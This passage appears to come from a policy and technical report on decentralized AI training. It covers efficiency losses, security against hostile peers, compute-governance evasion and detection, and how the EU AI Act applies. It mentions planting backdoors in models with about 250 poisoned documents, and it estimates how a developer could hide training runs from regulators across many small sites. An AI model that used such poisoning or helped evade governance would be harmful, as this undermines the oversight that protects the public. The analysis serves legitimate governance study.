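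Epoch AI thinks this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. But at 20-fold a year, a run would reach 50 times today's size in 1.3 years and 5,000 times in 2.8 years. Three to six years fits growth of fourfold a year, which is the rate at which decentralized training gains on the frontier, not its own growth rate. In 2.8 years, frontier runs growing fivefold annually would reach about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 15 times what a network with Bitcoin's money could manage. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training won't catch up this decade, and its reference cases support that conclusion more strongly than its stated timetable does.

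The largest companies can also use distributed methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a single-owner run across several sites with ten gigawatts of power. Such a run could use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

### How much efficiency each new peer costs

Adding peers doesn't increase training progress in proportion. Epoch AI estimates that training across 10,000 nodes needs about six times as much computation as training on one. The estimate starts from a 1.5-fold increase at eight nodes, which is about 14.5% for each of the three doublings from one node. Continuing at that rate for the 13.3 doublings needed to reach 10,000 nodes gives a factor of about six. The underlying data come from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues,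 2025), which tested no more than eight copies of a model, so the estimate extends more than a thousandfold beyond them.

The penalty for using eight copies shrinks as models grow. Charles and colleagues found that loss was 3.9% higher than in conventional training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. In their formula for conventional training, loss falls slowly as computation rises, so making up for a loss r times as high takes about r²¹ times as much computation. The penalty is therefore equivalent to needing 2.2 times as much computation for the small model and 1.3 times as much for the large one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that eight copies matched conventional training on benchmarks at up to nine billion parameters.

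Results with more copies are worse. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) used up to 128 copies of a 178-million-parameter model. With 128 copies, the loss was 16.5% higher than in conventional training. By the same formula, that is equivalent to using about 25 times less compute, whereas Epoch AI's method would predict 2.6 times less. A better way of combining updates reduced the penalty to 9.7%, equivalent to seven times less compute.

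These figures probably overstate the penalty for a large open run. The model was small, and Horoi and colleagues divided a fixed batch among all the copies, so each got only two text sequences per step, compared with 192 for a peer in Covenant-72B.

Part of the penalty comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model. Suppose two peers calculate gradients of +3 and −1 for one parameter, and the optimizer keeps only the sign. If they average first, they get +1 and take a full step. If each applies the optimizer first, they get +1 and −1, which cancel out. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) tested optimizers whose updates combine better, using 8 to 96 copies of the model. At 96 copies, the best reduced the penalty by up to six percentage points compared with existing methods, and the remaining gap narrowed as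 models and datasets grew.

Better averaging might weaken security. The method Horoi and colleagues propose makes all the main directions in the combined update equally strong, which keeps a few from dominating. It might also strengthen a weak direction shared by a handful of attackers, but this is a guess, because their experiments had no attackers.

### Security with 18,000 peers

Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 contributing peers per round, so each peer slot supplied about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP over the full run. Matching Grok 4's training compute in the same time would take about 18,000 such peers, even if efficiency fell no further. Together they would need more than 140,000 B200 chips, costing over $4 billion at $30,000 each.

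With many more participants, an operator would have to expect some to be hostile. If one participant in 1,000 is hostile, a group of 17 has a 1.7% chance of including an attacker, while a group of 18,000 would include 18 on average.

Checking would also have to grow with the number of peers. The first version of Gauntlet ran its loss test on five peers per round. At that rate, testing all 18,000 once would take 3,600 rounds, more than half the length of the Covenant-72B run. An operator could add validators as peers join, but it would have to own them all or find another way to trust them. The protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues spreads the checking among the peers, but the security traffic each peer handles grows with the square of the number of peers. With 18,000 peers, each would handle roughly 300 million numbers, or more than a gigabyte at ordinary precision, which is close to the size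 of a compressed update in Covenant-72B.

Pluralis had trouble coordinating a much smaller group. When volunteers joined its run, the company's own machines took nine to ten times as long to look up or store shared information, so Avraham and colleagues admitted newcomers gradually.

A larger group reduces the influence of any one peer. With 18,000 peers, an equal share of the average would fall from 5.9% to less than 0.006%, so a lone saboteur could do much less damage with an update of normal size. Gaining a fixed share would also become more expensive. Filling a fifth of Covenant-72B's 20 places took four peers with 32 chips in total, worth about $1 million, while a fifth of 18,000 peers would need nearly 29,000 chips, worth more than $850 million. This protection works only if the checks force every identity to do real computation.

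Limiting an attacker to a small share of the training run may protect less against backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one, regardless of how much clean text the model saw. Nobody has tested whether that holds when the system averages one attacker's update with thousands of honest ones.

Mistakes would waste more compute as well. Restoring a clean copy of the model from one day earlier would discard about 3,000 chip-hours of work in a run like Covenant-72B, but more than three million in one the size of Grok 4. The finished model would also be a much more attractive target for attackers.

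### Which limit comes first

A shortage of computation is the first limit on frontier-class training. Even with a perfect defence that added no overhead, Covenant AI would have had few extra peers to admit. Including all 24.4 active peers in the average round, instead of 16.9, would have increased the counted computation by at most 44%, while the gap to frontier compute is about a thousandfold. Pluralis had more volunteers than places, but it received requests to join from 612 internet addresses over the whole run, about ten times the number it could admit at once. Ten times Pluralis-8B's computation would still be less than Covenant-72B's.

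Limited compute and weak Byzantine tolerance aren't completely separate problems, because better security might attract owners of large data centres who now stay away. But there is no evidence that these owners are withholding a thousand times the current supply of compute because they fear Byzantine peers.

For less ambitious models, Byzantine tolerance can become a limit before compute does. Attacks helped bring down IOTA's 15-billion-parameter run long before it approached frontier scale. A company considering Covenant-72B also can't rule out a backdoor, and training the model on more chips wouldn't make that possible.

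Unsolved Byzantine tolerance would replace compute as the first limit on open runs at the frontier if a network could pay thousands of anonymous data-centre owners to join, as Bitcoin pays its miners. The same could happen without such a network if better training methods let a few dozen peers produce a frontier-class model. In either case, the operator would have enough compute but no proven way to protect the model from the people supplying that compute. If known companies supplied the same hardware instead, the operator could vet them and might reach the frontier without solving Byzantine tolerance.

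## Whether distributed training escapes regulation

To regulate a training run, a government has to know about the run and find someone it can order to change or stop it. Both are fairly easy while frontier training takes place in data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide. Critics of compute governance argue that distributed training will remove this advantage.

### The case against compute thresholds

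Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, criticises this approach in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He wrote it after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest models. Ball argues that a developer could divide 10²⁶ operations among many data centres to hide the full size of the run. The bill would have made data centres verify the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a regulated model. Ball thinks people can see from such a rule how to avoid it, because they only have to stay below the limit at each data centre.

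He doubted that millions of home computers would ever train a model together, and he didn't know whether a run could combine different companies' data centres or different types of chip. Later runs have done both on a small scale. Orion-100B used GPUs rented from several providers, and Pluralis-8B used several models of GPU.

Two of Ball's other objections apply even if every training run takes place in one building. First, computation keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold applies to smaller and smaller companies. Second, if governments raise the threshold, they miss small models that have become as capable as the old large ones. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4 appeared, models with eight billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. If he is right, compute thresholds would be a poor long-term tool.

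Supporters of decentralized training see the loss of central control as an advantage. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, published by Pluralis Research, Long (2024) calls for a publicly owned and uncensored competitor to the few companies that dominate AI. He expects decentralized networks to guarantee access to models and let participants govern them. He also thinks these networks could become larger than any company's data centres. Bitcoin mining used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times his estimate for the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024.

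The comparison with Bitcoin leaves out the problem of trust. Anyone can check a Bitcoin miner's answer with one quick calculation, so the network can accept work from strangers. Nobody has a similarly quick way to check a pseudo-gradient exactly. Long mentions verification only at the end, as a subject for future articles.

### Replies to two different claims

Ball and Long use "decentralized training" to mean different things. Ball is mainly concerned with one developer that uses several data centres, which Kryś and colleagues call distributed training. Long means a network of many independent owners. Replies to their two claims should therefore be considered separately.

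Transformer's reply, from March 2025, is about large developers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, told the publication that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even if they spread it over several sites. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power, and could share this information to catch a customer who splits a run among them. The article also argues that secret sites would be hard to connect, because laying the fibre-optic cable would require large, visible construction projects.

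The argument about cables is weaker now that Covenant-72B's peers have exchanged compressed updates over the internet, which shows that a distributed run doesn't necessarily need new cables. The argument about ownership still holds, because low-communication methods change how developers use chips without reducing the number they need. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

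Epoch AI's reply is about independent owners, who it thinks are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. But it acknowledges that decentralized projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centres. If strangers can train a model of a certain size together, monitoring large data centres won't prevent others from training models of that size. As open runs grow, this will apply to more models.

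### Why a single owner doesn't need Byzantine tolerance

A company that trains a model across its own data centres has no untrusted peers. Its chips can still fail and an intruder could break in, but the company chooses the software, can inspect every machine and can replace any that are faulty or compromised. Weak Byzantine tolerance therefore constrains only training runs among strangers, not distributed training by a single owner.

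The argument that unsolved Byzantine tolerance keeps AI training governable has a serious gap, because the actors most able to pay for a frontier run don't need help from strangers. A government may still be able to regulate these actors because they own large amounts of hardware, whether or not they can defend themselves against Byzantine peers.

A vetted consortium lies between these cases. Its members know each other, and a government can usually identify them and take them to court. But vetting can protect the operator from sabotage without giving a regulator any information, and companies that trust each other not to sabotage a model may also trust each other to keep it secret.

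Secrecy gets harder as more people become involved. Suppose 100 people know about an illegal run, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 500 people, it is less than 1%. Real insiders aren't independent, since the organisers would choose people they expected to stay quiet. But a consortium still has more potential informants than a single company the size of one of its members.

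### How much training a developer could hide

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated what a well-funded developer could do in secret if it spread its hardware over many small sites with ordinary internet connections and reported neither the sites nor the model. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

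Rahman compared this strategy with the strictest rules in the literature, an international agreement that MIRI researchers proposed in 2025. It would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The agreement would also cover smaller groups that work together over a network, but inspectors who found one small site might be unable to prove it was part of a larger run.

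The study's efficiency model starts with the operations that the chips perform and subtracts the losses that come from distributing them:

C(local) = C(performed) × η(interval) × η(compression) × η(copies) × η(activations)

C(local) is the amount of training at one site that would have the same effect. Each η is the share of the computation that remains after one kind of loss:

- η(interval) accounts for copies of the model drifting apart between exchanges. It equals 1 − α log₁₀(H), where H is the number of local steps. Rahman sets α at about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters, so 50 local steps leave 91% of the computation.
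- η(compression) accounts for information lost when peers compress their updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99, based on Covenant-72B.
- η(copies) accounts for averaging copies that have trained on different text. This is usually the largest loss, and the factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.
- η(activations) applies only when the developer splits the model into pipeline stages and compresses the data passing between them.

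Small sites also have too little memory for a very large model, so the developer may have to train a smaller model on more text than is efficient. Rahman multiplies C(local) by another factor, χ, to account for this. The result is the amount of well-planned conventional training that would produce an equally good model.

Suppose a developer performs 10²⁵ operations without splitting the model into stages, and the three remaining efficiency factors are 0.91, 0.99 and 0.5. C(local) is then about 4.5 × 10²⁴. If χ is 0.6, the model is as good as one trained conventionally with 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so nearly three quarters of the computation brought no benefit.

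Rahman concludes that a developer could still exceed every threshold now in law or proposed. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million to reach 10²⁴ FLOP of C(local), $31 million to reach 10²⁵, and $3.8 billion to reach 10²⁶. The 10²⁵ figure is about three times the cost of the same training at one site, so slow connections would make evasion expensive but would not prevent it.

The models would be weaker than those totals suggest. The study's figures imply that in the most expensive case, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to produce a model only as good as one from a conventional run of 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is about a 24th of the computation used to train Grok 4. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh when a model has trained on only a little more text than is efficient, since developers often do this on purpose to get a small model that is cheap to run. But in this case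 the excess is extreme. Rahman claims that a developer could both cross a legal threshold and match the frontier, but the study supports the first claim much more convincingly than the second.

The cost estimates also allow about two years for training. Rahman derives this limit from a formula that Epoch AI published in 2022:

T = 1 / (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

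If all three grow quickly, a developer that starts later with better technology and more money will overtake one still running an old job. The proposed agreement would slow this growth, in which case the formula gives 740 days. At today's rates, it gives about four and a half months, and the same machines could do less than a fifth of the work in that time. Rahman argues that even a six-month run could pass the thresholds. But the quoted costs are minimums for 740-day runs, so a shorter run would need several times as much hardware.

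Rahman acknowledges large uncertainties. The main factors come from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, but the study extrapolates them to up to 250 times more copies. At the highest levels of compute, the developer would also need tens of trillions of tokens of fresh text, more than anyone has collected from the open web. The study includes no hostile peers, which is reasonable for a single owner, but its cost estimates therefore don't apply to a run among strangers.

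### How governments could detect hidden training

Rahman recommends combining several countermeasures, since no single one would reliably expose a determined state. One is a register of who owns AI chips and when they change hands. Distributed training needs more chips than training at one site, so it is harder to hide when a register covers most of the world's supply.

A chip could also help prove its location by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can't be more than 400 kilometres away. Today's chips don't have this feature, and manufacturers can't add it to many of those already in use, so the method would miss many chips for years.

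Rahman also wants governments to count memory when they decide which groups of chips need registration. Existing proposals count only processing speed, but memory determines how large a model a site can train efficiently. The new limit would be 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that a developer would then need about five times as many unregistered sites to produce a model of the same quality, and that a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost about 50% more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which announced the change to the proposed agreement, said the cost would nearly double. Even at the higher estimate, the extra cost probably matters less than the extra sites, which would give investigators more purchases and staff to find.

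This is also why Rahman favours rewards for whistleblowers. A developer that uses hundreds of sites needs people to install and maintain the machines, and any of them could report the developer. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In 2026, the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests a similar scheme for unauthorised training, which could start without new hardware. Rahman expects it to work well against private developers but poorly against foreign governments, whose employees would be harder to reach and protect.

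Governments could also audit suspicious purchases, much as they look for people who split bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. Inspectors could then visit sites at short notice. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022, which sets a precedent for inspections between rivals. Evidence from one site might lead investigators to the others.

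Rahman rejects limiting internet speeds, which would harm everyone else, and monitoring internet traffic, which is unlikely to work because the traffic is encrypted and distributed training doesn't need unusually large amounts of it.

Measures aimed at hardware could reach some open runs too. By Rahman's figures for chips of the same generation, each Covenant-72B peer's eight B200s had about the processing power of 18 H100s, so MIRI's proposal would have required every peer to register. The gaming cards in Pluralis-8B would individually have been far below the limit. The agreement would still cover them as a network, but several hundred ordinary computers would be much harder for a government to find than a few dozen expensive servers.

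### Where a regulator could intervene in an open run

A regulator that learns about an open run may not need to find every peer, because it can focus on the parties that provide the run's essential services.

| Point of control | Example | What a regulator could demand | What changes if strangers take it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing updates | Leading validator in Covenant-72B | Reject certain updates or stop choosing any | No single checker can stop the run |
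| Admitting peers | Pluralis's Authorizer | Refuse or expel participants | Peers would have to agree to exclude someone |
| Storing updates | Cloudflare in Covenant-72B | Close accounts or provide records | No company holds the updates or account records |
| Paying peers | Bittensor, whose upgrades need three people's approval | Change the network's rules or stop supporting the run | No small group can be ordered to change the rules |
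| Distributing the model | A public model repository | Remove the model or restrict downloads | Users can share copies directly |

Progress on Byzantine tolerance would mainly threaten the control over updates and admissions, which the 2021 protocol already leaves to the peers. The remaining services could be decentralized even if Byzantine tolerance stayed weak. For example, a future run could store updates with a network of independent providers instead of Cloudflare, with some inconvenience.

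These controls may also be weaker than they look. If a regulator had shut down Covenant-72B's leading validator, another might have taken over. Even if the shutdown had interrupted the run, every active peer had a complete copy of the model, so some of them could have restarted it elsewhere.

Pluralis-8B would have been easier to stop, because a court order to shut down Pluralis's machines would have left the volunteers without the model's first and last layers. Training in pipeline stages can therefore bring in many more strangers while giving a regulator more control, as long as one company keeps part of the model.

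Paying peers in cryptocurrency gives governments another point of control, because most peers eventually want ordinary money. A government could pressure the exchanges where peers sell their tokens. This would discourage people who train for profit but wouldn't affect volunteers or anyone willing to lose money.

If strangers took over all five services, no central party could stop the run. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". A government would then have to act against individual peers, chip sellers and cloud companies. It could also regulate how people use the finished model. Kryś and colleagues point out that even when anyone can download a model, running it on a large scale takes specialised hardware, most of which is in data centres.

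### How current law applies to Covenant-72B

The EU's AI Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and performs many kinds of language task, so it almost certainly qualifies. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B took less than 10²³ FLOP, although a model below that threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

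The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much computation to reach this threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, but Covenant-72B is far behind the leading models.

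Providers of open-source models have fewer duties if the model doesn't pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model.

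Making money from a model can end its open-source exemption. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists charging for access and requiring payment for essential features as examples. Covenant-72B's tokens went to the people who trained it, so they probably don't count as charging users. A larger successor to Pluralis-8B wouldn't qualify as open source if Pluralis kept part of the model secret so that contributors could share the profits.

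Even open-source providers need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training content. This is difficult for Covenant AI because Gauntlet let peers add any text they liked. The company can describe the text it assigned, but a pseudo-gradient doesn't reveal what else a peer used. It could require peers to report their extra text but couldn't easily check their reports.

Measuring the computation is difficult for the same reason. The Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30% in either direction, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Covenant AI could only estimate how many tokens its peers used. It is also unclear whether a provider should count work that the validator rejected. Counting it could raise the total by up to 44%. These uncertainties don't affect Covenant-72B's classification, but they could affect that of an open run close to 10²⁵ FLOP.

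A run of that size would also face a more basic legal conflict, because a provider of a model with systemic risk must protect the model and, where appropriate, its physical infrastructure from the start of pretraining. In a run like Covenant-72B, that infrastructure belongs to strangers, and each has a full copy of the model. Even an operator that had solved Byzantine tolerance could therefore decide to vet peers, because rejecting false updates doesn't protect their machines from theft or intrusion.

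The operator would also have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, possibly before training ends. The law is based on the assumption that providers reserve their computing power in advance. The operator of an open run may not know how many people will join, but it can estimate the total computation from the planned size of the model and the amount of training text.

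The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their availability in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Covenant-72B doesn't get the extra year that the law gives to models released before August 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the postponements listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concern high-risk uses and the labelling of AI-generated content, not the duties of general-purpose model providers. The enforcement news so far is about much larger developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

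California's SB 53, enacted in 2025 after the veto of SB 1047, sets a much higher threshold. As Rahman summarises it, developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish safety information, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risks. They can face penalties of up to $1 million. Covenant-72B used about 0.5% of that much computation. A federal order requiring developers to report runs above the same threshold ended in January 2025.

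### Who is the provider when strangers supply the compute?

The AI Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Supplying the computing power isn't part of the definition. If one company trains a model for another, and the second company releases it, the second company is the provider.

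Covenant AI is therefore the most likely provider of Covenant-72B. It started the run, designed the training and named the model after itself, and it paid the peers for their work through the network. Doing that work, operating the validator or hosting the finished files doesn't make someone the provider. The definition of a provider covers free releases only if they are part of a commercial activity. Covenant AI used the run to develop its business, so it would have trouble arguing that the release wasn't commercial.

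If a vetted consortium develops a model, the provider is usually either its coordinator or the consortium itself. *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, notes that regulators will decide case by case. Members would be wise to agree in their contract who the provider is before training begins, because the duties for models with systemic risk start with pretraining.

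A network without an operator would be much harder to fit into the law. The best candidate for the model's provider might be whoever first published the finished model under a name. If that person were anonymous, the Commission would have nobody to fine. A group of unpaid volunteers could also argue that it wasn't engaged in a commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

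In contests such as Teutonic, strangers take turns improving one model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did. For Covenant-72B, that would be about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Hundreds of people could each stay below this threshold and together train a very different model, without any of them clearly becoming its provider.

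The law could still apply to a European company that built such a model into a product, because that company has its own duties as the provider of an AI system. If the original developer had explicitly excluded use in the EU, the company would also take over the developer's duties for the model. It would then have to describe training that it hadn't organised and whose data it might never have seen.
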